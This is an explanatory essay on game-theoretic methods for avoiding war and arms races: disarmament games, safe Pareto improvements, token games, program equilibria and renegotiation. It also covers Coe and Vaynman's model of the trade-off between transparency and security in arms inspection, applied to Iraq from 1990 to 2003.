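In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can't reach cooperation by giving up defection one at a time, because once one player gives it up, the other has no reason to do the same. Deng and Conitzer add a third action, which they call Painful. The game is symmetric, so the table lists only one player's payoffs for each of its actions.

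| Own action | Rival cooperates | Rival defects | Rival plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Painful** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Defect still dominates, so without disarmament each player gets 1. If one player gives up Defect and its rival keeps and plays it, the first player's best reply is Painful, and both get 0.5. If the rival gives up Defect too, Cooperate becomes the best choice for both, and each gets 3. The rival therefore also gives up Defect. The first player can disarm first because it can still play Painful, which makes exploiting it unattractive.

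*Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) applies the idea to weapons. Scrapping a weapon removes every plan that uses it, but a state always keeps the option of using no weapons. In the paper's example, each side has two weapons, *x* and *y*. Using *x* raises its owner's payoff by 1 and lowers the rival's by 2. Using *y* only lowers the rival's payoff by 2. By default both use *x*, and each gets −1. They can reach 0 each if the first side scraps *x*, the second scraps both weapons, and the first then scraps *y*. If the second side refuses to disarm, the first can retaliate with *y*, leaving the second with −1 at best.

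If the sides have only *x*, they can still disarm by reducing their stocks in small steps. A side's payoff is its own remaining fraction of *x* minus twice its rival's. If the first side cuts its stock to one half and the second keeps everything, the second gets 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0, the same as it would get from full disarmament. If the first side cut to one quarter instead, the second could get 0.5 by keeping everything. Halving is the largest cut that gives the rival no reason to stop. By taking turns to halve, the sides can get as close to zero weapons as they like.

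The two sides must not know in advance which cut will be the last, because the side due to make it would then have no reason to go through with it. Deng and Conitzer suggest a public coin toss after each step, with a small chance of ending the process.

The first side takes a risk. If its rival stops after the first cut, it gets 1/2 − 2 = −1.5, compared with −1 if nobody had disarmed. The rival has no reason to stop, but that isn't enough for an SPI. Deng and Conitzer acknowledge that there is always another equilibrium in which nobody disarms, but they think it reasonable to expect players to reach the better one. They also leave out imperfect observation and rearmament, both of which worry governments.

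When players can disarm gradually, they can provably reach any feasible set of payoffs in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself. Since there may be many such sets, the players still have to agree on which one to aim for. Sauerberg and Oesterheld object that results of this kind leave the original dispute in place, since parties who disagree about the default will also disagree about which target improves on it. Safe Pareto improvements and gradual disarmament are more useful together, because the first can identify an end state that neither side has reason to fear and the second can provide a way to get there.

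### Settling a dispute with tokens

In many disputes, no ban is a safe Pareto improvement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* offers another method, the *token game*. Instead of acting directly, each party writes a word on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The parties have agreed in advance what they will do in the real world for each combination of words, and outsiders can check whether they do it.

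In the example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. The payoffs are the same as for the two heavily armed states above, with sending the navy as the daring option. Suppose each country expects to get 5 because it thinks the other will back down. No single agreed outcome can give both more than 3.5, so neither would accept a fixed settlement, but they might accept the token game.

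| Words revealed | Default payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One "navy", one "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the games are isomorphic and nobody does worse in any row. An earlier draft by Sauerberg and Oesterheld gives −5.5 for the clash, which does not fit the formula.

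The extra value comes from outcomes that the countries would never reach by themselves. Each could claim the whole seaway, including its rival's waters, but a country that does so alone suffers so much international outrage that the action is strictly dominated. If both claim the whole seaway, one by navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1, for a total of 7, which is higher than in any default outcome. To produce expected payoffs of 5 and 2, the countries hold a lottery in which the one that wrote "navy" has a two in three chance of getting the 8.

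Like the third ban, the token game makes a clash less harmful, but each country still dares with probability 3/13 because the token game also improves the outcomes of defeat and compromise, which the third ban did not. Relative to the winner's payoff of 5, the shortfall from a clash falls from 15 to 9, the shortfall from defeat from 5 to 3, and the shortfall from a compromise from 3 to 1.8. Each shortfall is 60% of what it was, so daring is as attractive a gamble as before.

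To produce the payoff of −4 when both countries write "navy", they must toss a coin and fight a real naval war if it comes up one way. The weak point is that both would then rather call it off. If they expected to call it off and share the seaway instead, each would do better to write "navy" whatever the other wrote, and the token game would fail as the army ban did in the Demand Game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that reputation or an outside authority could enforce such commitments. That is plausible for companies with a contract, but no authority can compel two states to fight a war that neither wants.

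Token games also don't exist for every dispute. If no party can do better than in a given default outcome without another doing worse, an SPI must leave that outcome's payoffs unchanged. If there are two such outcomes with different payoffs for each party, two points on each party's conversion formula are fixed. The formula is a straight line, so those two points determine it, and no payoff can change. In the Demand Game, the two outcomes in which one country takes the desert are both of this kind, because no outcome has a total payoff above 2. The game therefore has no SPI that uses tokens alone.

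The parties could avoid tokens if each could prove what it would have done by default. They could then agree to replace any bad outcome with a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in that case an SPI exists whenever some default outcome can be improved. Military rivals would have to reveal their real war plans to do this.

### Burning value, side payments and outside contracts

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the parties three further powers.

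The first is to destroy something they value, which economists call burning money. This can help because a token game must keep each party's payoffs in proportion, and sometimes the only available improvement gives one side too much. In one of their games, an outcome worth 4 to the first player and 0 to the second has to become one worth 5 and 0, but the closest available outcome gives 5 to each. The second player therefore promises to burn all 5 of its own, and gains nothing from the arrangement. They prove that whenever a two-player game needs money burning to have a token game SPI, at most one player can gain from it. A state that cared even slightly about its rival's relative gains would refuse to be the player that gains nothing.

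Side payments are more useful. In the game *Chicken with Concede*, the second player has an extra option, which is to concede everything.

| | 2 dares | 2 swerves | 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so Player 2 never concedes by default. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, 8, and with payments the players can divide that total as they like. They agree to play a token game in which each payoff is half the original plus 2.5.

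| Token outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Clash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 2 concedes and 1 pays 3 |
| Only 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 2 concedes and 1 pays 5 |
| Neither dares | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 2 concedes and 1 pays 4 |

Unless both players dare, the agreement gives player 1 the prize, and the contest determines only how much player 1 pays. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6, and the agreement raises each player's expected payoff from 2.67 to 3.83. The agreement works well when one side values the prize much more than the other does, but the players must still be ready to fight after some token clashes.

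Payments cannot help if player 2 has no option to concede. Every outcome except a clash is then worth 6 in total, the highest available, so there is nothing extra to share. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a contract with an outsider in which the players promise never to clash. If both dare in the token game, they choose a peaceful outcome worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24. This leaves them with −18 between them, or −9 each, the same as if they had fought. The outsider buys this contract in advance, and the players split the price.

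If each player dares with probability 1/6, the contract pays out one time in 36 and is worth 24/36, or 2/3. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. The players gain whatever happens, but the outsider is making an ordinary bet and may lose money.

For arms control, this has an advantage over the other token games because no war takes place. The promise may also be easier to enforce, because the outsider wants its 24, whereas neither player wants to fight after a token clash.

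That interest is also a danger, because the outsider profits when both players dare. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider cannot influence the players. They also require that the players make no other commitments before the sale and do not learn the price until after the token game, since they could infer from a high price that the outsider expects a clash. A bank might meet these conditions in a commercial dispute, but it is hard to think of anyone who could buy a contract on a war between great powers, collect damages on that scale, and have no influence over either side.

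### How often do such agreements exist?

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, 350,000 in all. They drew each payoff independently from between 0 and 1, then used a computer to search each game for the SPI with the largest total gain. The comparison included the original method, in which the parties give their representatives new instructions, but not bans.

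| What the parties can commit to | Share of games with an SPI |
|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% |
| New instructions to representatives | 6.4% |
| New instructions, with payments | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game, with money burning | 10.6% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% |

Without payments, SPIs are rare, and token games add little to what agreeing on a single outcome can achieve. One reason is that every method except agreeing on a single outcome needs strictly dominated actions, which random games often lack. Deleting actions that do worse than some random mixture of others as well raised the share of random games with an SPI to 13.5% for plain token games and 51.6% for token games with payments.

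The 46.3% is less encouraging than it looks because in 33% of all games, the token game with payments could benefit only one player, leaving the other exactly as well off as before. Both could gain in only about 13%. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that players can transfer any amount without loss, while governments would struggle to compensate a rival with anything worth as much as territory or security.

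Random games are also a poor model of military rivalry because their payoffs are independent, so an outcome that is good for one player is no more likely than any other to be bad for its opponent. Rivals' interests conflict much more, which probably leaves fewer outcomes that both would prefer to the default. But arms races may contain dominated options more often than random games do, because each side feels forced to build weapons that both would be better off without. The experiment can therefore rank the methods but cannot show how many real disputes have a safe agreement.

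There may be several safe agreements, and the parties may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld counted the games in which both players could gain but disagreed about which SPI was best. This happened in 0.2% of games with new instructions alone and in 8.4% with token games and payments, because payments let the players divide the gain in many ways. Two states could each prefer every available safe agreement to having none, and still fail to sign one because they cannot agree on which one.

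## Would each state choose to agree?

Disagreement over which safe agreement to sign is called the *SPI selection problem*. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni lists it among three risks that might lead a party to refuse a change that leaves nobody worse off. The other two concern the rival's demands. An SPI is safe compared with the strategies the parties would otherwise have used, but a government may worry that its willingness to agree will change its rival's strategy.

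### Three reasons to refuse

A rival that joins the agreement may demand more because the agreement has made conflict less damaging. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. In the desert dispute, the commissions must treat a clash between leaders as war, but a parliament could still appoint a more stubborn commission.

A rival that stays out of the agreement may demand more too. It might take a state's willingness to settle for a harmless contest as a sign that the state fears a real one. The state that made the offer would then face a more aggressive opponent, with no agreement to limit the damage.

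Or both sides may want an SPI but insist on different ones. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that this could happen with the lottery described earlier, which replaces a war over territory. One side might want the odds to match its chance of winning the war, and the other might want even odds. Suppose the territory is worth 10, A would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side loses 4 by fighting. War then gives A 3 on average and B −1. A lottery at A's odds gives them 7 and 3, while an even lottery gives them 5 each. Both sides prefer either lottery to war, but if each insists on the lottery it prefers, they fight.

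### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

A state also needs some protection against being the only one to keep the agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse this with a *program game*, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Two copies of this program cooperate, and each player gets 3. If a player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, so this is a *program equilibrium*.

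Each parliament in the desert dispute can similarly instruct its commission to follow the SPI if the rival parliament has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to send the army to demand the desert. If Bobbesia gives any other instruction, it faces Aliceland's army and can get at most 0, by holding back. Under the SPI, it gets at least 0, its payoff when only Aliceland's leader makes a demand, so it never gains by refusing.

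Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 1 extends this to every SPI. It shows that there is a program equilibrium in which the players use the SPI, provided that the default gives each player at least its *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff that the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. Bobbesia's minimax payoff is 0. The proof has the other players punish any player that refuses, so that it gets no more than its minimax payoff. The default gives it at least that much, and the SPI gives it at least as much as the default, so it cannot gain by refusing.

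The theorem shows that an SPI can be stable once both sides expect it, but not that they will come to expect it. If two parties prefer different SPIs, each SPI has its own program equilibrium. Mistakes can also do great harm. If Aliceland wrongly concluded that Bobbesia's instruction did not match its own, it would send an army against a country that had none.

### How renegotiation works

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether each party, acting alone and on its own beliefs about the other, which may be wrong, would choose to add an SPI to its strategy. In their example, AI assistants arrange a meeting for two people, here called Alice and Bob. Slot 1 gives Alice 3 and Bob 1, slot 2 gives Alice 1 and Bob 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. If each person is confident that the other will yield, Alice insists on slot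 1 and Bob on slot 2, so they don't meet.

The renegotiation strategy described earlier keeps each party's original plan and adds a fallback for when the two plans clash. If Alice adds one and Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, her program follows her original plan. If Bob's program proposes the same improvement, both parties do better. Alice therefore never loses by adding the fallback, as long as Bob's program doesn't punish her for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues find punishment implausible because, when there is no deal, Alice's program treats Bob exactly as it would have without the fallback.

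This argument still requires both sides to propose the same improvement. Alice might propose slot 1 and Bob slot 2, which recreates the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule chosen beforehand selects a shared outcome that the parties cannot jointly improve on by switching to another shared outcome. If they don't overlap, the original plans stand. The parties have to agree on the rule, but they have no reason to fight over it, since each can offset any bias by changing its own set.

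Alice's set will include slot 1, her favourite. Adding slot 3 whatever Bob's program is could leave her worse off. Suppose Bob would accept slot 3, but would also accept a lottery with an even chance of slot 1 or no meeting, which is worth 1.5 to Alice and 0.5 to him. If both options are in Alice's set, the rule might select slot 3, which is worth only 1 to her. Her program should therefore add slot 3 only if, given Bob's program, she would otherwise get 1 or less.

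How much Alice can safely offer depends on each party's *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between the two. Each person's lowest payoff in these outcomes is 1, so each has a Pareto meet minimum of 1.

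When the original plans would give both people 0, Alice adds every outcome that gives Bob exactly 1 and herself at least 1. Bob adds every outcome that gives Alice exactly 1 and himself at least 1. Both additions include slot 3, so Alice and Bob can now meet, and each gets at least 1 instead of 0.

Alice has a reason not to offer more. If she also offered slot 2, Bob could remove slot 1 from his own set and guarantee himself a payoff of 3. Alice would then get 1, whereas Bob might otherwise have accepted slot 1, which gives her 3. The outcomes she does add give Bob no such reason to narrow his set, because none of them gives him more than 1.

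DiGiovanni and colleagues' Theorem 3 generalises the example. It assumes that the parties are certain nobody will punish these additions, and that a party will add acceptable outcomes to its set when doing so doesn't change its expected payoff. Each party then expects to do at least as well by making the additions, and if all the parties make them, each gets at least its Pareto meet minimum. These assumptions can't guarantee more, because each party may be so confident of getting its favourite outcome that it won't offer anything more generous.

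### What the guarantee is worth

If both countries in the desert dispute have armies and can only demand the desert or hold back, the worst efficient outcome for each is to yield, which gives it 0. Renegotiation would therefore replace a war worth −3 to each country with something worth at least 0. Macé and colleagues apply the same reasoning to mutual assured destruction. The result rules out annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

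The guarantee is much weaker if yielding could mean conquest. In the full Demand Game, a country with an army can invade a country without one, which gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. This outcome is efficient, because any change that helped the victim would hurt the invader. Each country's Pareto meet minimum is then −5, which is worse than war, so the result protects neither country from war. Governments that believe defeat would mean occupation or the end of the regime may be in this position.

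The published method also has a flaw, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out. The programs offer the fallback to any counterpart that renegotiates, even one that has hardened its terms, so a counterpart has little to lose by pushing harder. This undermines the reason for believing that nobody would punish the offer, though Theorem 3 still shows what follows from that belief. DiGiovanni thinks the offer can be made conditional on the counterpart not hardening its terms, but has not yet confirmed formally that this repair works.

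### Keeping demands fixed

A counterpart will want some assurance that joining an SPI won't lead the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni offers two provisional definitions of this assurance.

*Participation independence* means that a party makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart agrees to the SPI. Agreeing therefore doesn't weaken the counterpart's bargaining position. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, participation independence holds automatically because the parties choose their strategies independently and renegotiation leaves the original demands unchanged.

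A party's demands satisfy *foreknowledge independence* if it would have made the same demands knowing in advance that its counterpart would refuse to take part. In DiGiovanni's example, a party demands 60% of the pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50% had it known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. Its demands satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

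The difference matters if one side refuses the SPI. Suppose both sides expect an SPI to soften any conflict, so each demands 60%. If one then refuses to take part, the demands add up to 120% and nothing softens the resulting conflict. If both had known there would be no SPI, each would have demanded 50% and they could have settled. DiGiovanni is unsure whether foreknowledge independence is strictly necessary, but notes that it would keep an attempted SPI from making conflict more likely when the other side refuses.

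DiGiovanni connects this idea to an objection by Vojtech Kovarik, who argued that the usual account of SPIs is unrealistic because it assumes that the possibility of an SPI doesn't affect the parties' earlier decisions. In practice, parties who know an SPI is available may prepare for the dispute differently.

The desert dispute shows how this could happen. Suppose Aliceland's parliament expects the SPI to be in force but has not yet appointed its commission. Under the SPI, a clash does the country no real harm, so the parliament will want commissioners who never back down. If Bobbesia's parliament reasons the same way, the leaders always clash, just as they would if nobody had told the commissions to treat a clash as war. The agreement is then no longer safe. If it collapses and both countries raise armies, their uncompromising commissions take them to war.

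If governments with tougher negotiators do better when clashes are harmless, other governments will tend to copy them, even if nobody plans the shift. An inspector would struggle to tell whether a government chose a tough negotiator because clashes are harmless or for some other reason.

Caspar Oesterheld accepts part of the objection. DiGiovanni quotes him as saying that it would be a problem if a plan to give an AI system surrogate goals in 20 years changed many of the planner's decisions in the meantime. Oesterheld proposes adopting the surrogate goal first and making other bargaining commitments afterwards. Someone who already dislikes a harmless clash as much as a war has no reason to invite a harmless clash by choosing a stubborn negotiator.

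That remedy may suit a machine whose designers can change its goals, but a cabinet cannot simply decide to care about a symbolic defeat as much as a real war. For governments, the objection is weakest in an isolated dispute where both sides chose their negotiators and set out their claims before anyone proposed the SPI. It is strongest between long-standing rivals, who have years to adjust their forces and demands to an agreement they expect.

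### Better than which alternative?

Oesterheld also raised the justification gap described earlier, which is that an SPI can be better than the default but still worse for one party than some third instruction.

A game from Oesterheld and Conitzer shows how large the difference can be. Two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects, and the robots are more productive if they choose the same one. As in the earlier, simpler game, Robot 1 can steal from a shared resource and Robot 2 can restrict access to it, and by default each does.

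| Projects chosen | Default payoffs | Payoffs without theft or restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose project 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Robot 1 chooses project 1, Robot 2 chooses project 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Robot 1 chooses project 2, Robot 2 chooses project 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both choose project 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Player 1 can create an SPI alone, by binding its robot not to steal and instructing it to value the projects as it would have by default. Robot 2 then has no need to restrict access, and both players do better in every row. But Player 1 could instead bind its robot to work on project 2 without stealing. Player 2's best response would be to join it there, giving Player 1 a certain payoff of 5, whereas under the SPI Player 1 might get only 2 or 3.

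Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other player may be ready to resist such tactics. People often punish what they consider unfair even when doing so leaves them worse off, and a player who expects more disputes may want a reputation for resisting coercion. If Player 2 sent its robot to project 1 anyway, it would get 2 instead of 3, but Player 1 would get 2 instead of 5. A state that can commit first therefore has much more reason to prefer an SPI if it expects its rival to resist an ultimatum than if it expects the rival to give way.

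The gap does not arise under DiGiovanni and colleagues' broader definition, because an ultimatum is one possible starting strategy. A state that favours an ultimatum can add a renegotiation fallback to it. In an example from DiGiovanni, A demands half of the influence over a future AI system's values, while B demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, both can keep their demands and still avoid the worst result, because if the demands clash, they fight for control without the device.

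This doesn't settle whether each party would choose to add the fallback, because the three risks remain.

### What a state would need

The theory assumes that both sides can make binding promises and see exactly what the other has promised. Governments can't fully do either. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries negotiating over the climate could pass bills that take effect only if other countries pass bills on certain terms. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention contracts that take effect only once everyone has signed. Many treaties already work this way, which keeps a state from being the only one bound but doesn't protect it from a rival that signs and later cheats, or from a new government that withdraws. A reliable promise also needs consequences for breaking it, such as retaliation, lost reputation or the cost of rebuilding what the state destroyed to comply.

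The counterpart must also be visible. Macé and colleagues assume that everyone knows every commitment is credible, for instance because the parties can read each other's source code. Inspections can give states part of this assurance by showing how many missiles a rival has. But renegotiation also depends on what the rival would have done if it had received a different offer or none, which inspectors cannot observe. A state would need to know this to check that its rival had not raised its demands because of the SPI. Macé and colleagues also assume that each party knows how much the other values every outcome. They think the result would extend easily to parties with private information, but governments have strong reasons to hide how much they would sacrifice to win.

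A state would also need to keep its negotiating position fixed and convince its rival that it had. It could publish its claims before discussing an SPI, or leave them to a court or commission that the agreement does not affect. These steps would support participation independence, though a government that expected an SPI might still inflate its claims before publishing them.

The published result also assumes that the parties commit independently, so neither can influence the other by moving first. But states usually negotiate in stages and often announce a position early to gain an advantage. DiGiovanni describes how two parties could each lock in a demand for 60% before either could verify what the other had done. A promise to back down if the demands prove incompatible might prevent this, but a party may refuse to make it for fear that its rival would exploit it. DiGiovanni reports unpublished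 work suggesting that the core argument for renegotiation does not need simultaneous commitment, but says this still needs closer checking.

Finally, each state must believe that its rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The formal argument assumes that the rival examines the offer closely enough to see that it concedes nothing. DiGiovanni notes that a party may ignore these details for fear of exploitation and look only at whether its counterpart uses SPIs at all. If a government treated every state that proposed one as weak, even a carefully limited offer would invite higher demands. A state that expected this would have good reason not to make the offer.

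## How much inspection does an agreement need, and how much can a state bear?

A government can watch a rival's factories even when it can't tell what the rival intends. If it would probably catch a violation in time to respond, the rival may keep a promise that it would otherwise break. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states make so few arms control agreements when arming is so expensive. Global military spending in 2016 was about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2% of world output.

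Inspection that proves a state is complying with an agreement may also reveal information an adversary can exploit. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. For example, someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Arms control agreements are usually said to be rare because states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

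### A builder and an inspector

In their model, states A and B bargain over a disputed benefit worth 1 in each period, such as the revenue from a territory. Only B can build a new weapon, and only A monitors. At the start of each period, A either offers B a share of the benefit or takes a costly action that ends the game. This action stands for anything A might do alone about B's weapons, such as invading, imposing sanctions or building more weapons of its own.

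If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it secretly decides whether to try to build the weapon. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ.

Everyone learns of a successful attempt at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If the attempt fails, A receives a warning with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. A never receives a false alarm, so a warning proves that B has cheated, though a failed attempt can go undetected. Coe and Vaynman think that occasional false alarms would make little difference. Frequent ones would weaken B's reason to comply, since A might punish it even if it complied.

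Without a deal, A offers B only the minimum B would accept. B tries to build the weapon because a stronger B could demand more, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Under a deal, A offers B a larger share and B doesn't build. If A catches B cheating, A stops offering the larger share and both states go back to acting as they would without a deal. B therefore doesn't need to be able to bind itself, as long as it gains more from keeping the deal than from cheating.

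### How much detection is enough?

Coe and Vaynman show that a deal without inspectors is possible exactly when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*).

The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating. *S* is the surplus, the total that the two states save by avoiding conflict or arming, and it is the most that A can offer B as a reward without ending up worse off than with no deal. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, which has probability λ, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ). The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because B cares a little less about next period's payoffs than this period's.

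The right side is what B expects to gain. *W* is its payoff from a conflict once it has the weapon, and *V* is its payoff if A catches it and the deal ends, so *W* − *V* is how much better off B is if it cheats successfully than if it is caught. B has a probability λ of succeeding one period later, and it pays *k* now for the attempt.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, *k* is 0.05 and *S* is 1. These numbers are illustrative. With this discount factor, the disputed benefit is worth 20 over all periods, so the surplus is a twentieth of it. If the prize is 5, the right side is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.425. The left side is 0.095 + 0.855τ, so τ, A's chance of detecting a failed attempt in each period, must be at least 0.386, or about 39%. The table shows how this minimum changes with the other numbers.

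| Prize (*W* − *V*) | Chance of success (λ) | Surplus (*S*) | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 42% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1 | More than 100% |

Doubling the prize makes the deal much harder to monitor. Halving the speed at which B can build the weapon, or doubling the losses from having no deal, offsets most of the added difficulty. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban because a few secret weapons matter less to a state whose rival already has 100. They also expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military value, since warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. They use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft.

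Coe and Vaynman's online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that can both arm. The same surplus then has to reward both for complying. If each faces a prize of 5 and they share a surplus of 1, each needs an 88% chance of detecting the other's attempts to arm, instead of the 39% needed when only one state can arm. If having both sides arm would also double the surplus, the required chance falls back to 39%.

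In the last row of the table, even certain detection isn't enough, because B has a 10% chance of finishing the weapon before A can respond. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming that periods are so short that B can make little progress in any one of them. If we divide each period into ten (λ = 0.01, *k* = 0.005, δ = 0.995) and keep the surplus at 1 and the prize at 12, A needs only an 11% chance of detection in each short period, or about a two-in-three chance over the original period. A has to be able to find out and react before B is likely to finish.

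Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed only whether B was building the weapon, and periods were short enough, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however large the prize. A might still respond too slowly to stop B from getting the weapon, but it would face the same problem without a deal. Signing would therefore leave A no weaker, and both states would save the cost of arming. The proof doesn't cover a weapon that a state could finish between one inspection and the next.

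### How much openness is too much?

Inspectors usually learn more than whether the other side is complying, and what they learn may help their own government win a war or an arms race. Let *g* be the amount by which this knowledge raises A's payoff from conflict above what it would get with no deal. Coe and Vaynman's second condition for a deal with inspectors can then take the form

*g* + λ(*W* − *V*) − *k*/δ ≤ *S*.

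Either state can abandon the deal. A can attack or arm while B is exposed, for a gain of *g*. B can expel the inspectors and start building openly, for a gain of λ(*W* − *V*) − *k*/δ. The deal must give each state at least as much as it could gain by leaving, and both shares must come from the surplus.

With the same illustrative numbers and a prize of 5, B could gain about 0.45 by leaving, so a deal is possible only if *g* is no more than 0.55. With a prize of 10, *g* can be no more than 0.05. A more valuable weapon therefore requires closer inspection and also makes B less able to bear it.

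To see how the two limits can be incompatible, suppose the prize is 5 and A can detect nothing without inspectors. Suppose also that *g* rises in proportion to the chance of detection, and that B's loss in a conflict equals A's gain.

| A's gain in conflict if detection were certain | Minimum detection needed | Maximum B can bear | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 100% | Yes |
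| 1 | 43% | 55% | Yes |
| 2 | 50% | 28% | No |

The minimum rises down the table because A can demand a larger share as it becomes stronger, which leaves less to reward B for complying. In the last row, deterring B would take inspection that detected half of its failed attempts, but that much inspection would make A prefer conflict to the deal. B foresees this and keeps the inspectors out. Inspection that detected only 28% of failed attempts would be safe for B, but B would then cheat. Any level between 28% and 50% is both too weak to deter B and too revealing for B to accept.

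The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce the material for a nuclear bomb, so inspectors can monitor a ban on making it by visiting a few sites. Turning the material into a bomb takes less time and is easier to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, and inspectors might have to search many military bases for it. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain the nuclear deal with Iran, which let inspectors thoroughly monitor reactors and centrifuge plants but not the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

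How much inspection a state can bear also depends on how open it already is. If civilian companies own the relevant factories and a free press reports on the country's affairs, inspectors will learn little that outsiders don't already know. A government that hides the condition of its army and economy has more to lose from the same visit.

A neutral inspector could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and to keep everything else from their rival's spies. Better satellites and sensors can also help by making inspectors unnecessary or by letting them check for a banned weapon without seeing much else. The superpowers used technology in both ways in their missile treaties.

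Inspection also makes it harder for an agreement to pass the strict test. In the model, neither state breaks a deal that meets both conditions, so the inspected state never suffers for having been open. But real agreements sometimes collapse, and B would then face a rival that had studied its defences. B might do worse than if it had never signed. The agreement would be safe for B only if the inspectors had learned nothing that would help its rival in a conflict, or if the benefits B received before the collapse made up for what they had learned.

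### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They chose these cases because they differ widely in period, weapons and kinds of states. This variety helps show how broadly the theory applies, but the cases are not a random sample of failed negotiations.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. That doesn't mean the trade-off caused all of that spending, since states in those races had other reasons to arm and some of their negotiations succeeded. Coe and Vaynman conclude only that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial portion of all failures to control arms.

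They argue that Iraq was strongly tempted to cheat and that outside monitoring was poor. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War and still had the scientists who could resume the work. It had hidden much of that programme from American intelligence, and for years after the war it hid most of its biological weapons programme too. Inspectors learned the full extent of these programmes only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. The United States therefore had no reason to trust a deal without very thorough inspections.

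Those inspections would have endangered Saddam. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Inspectors needed to search the palaces where Saddam lived because they were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the security organisation that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. Iraqi officials obstructed inspectors mostly at such sites. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his advisers discuss the danger that the inspectors' demands posed to the regime.

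American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons to hide, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. If inspectors had posed no danger to his regime, Saddam could have let them search anywhere, and they would have shown the Americans that he had disarmed.

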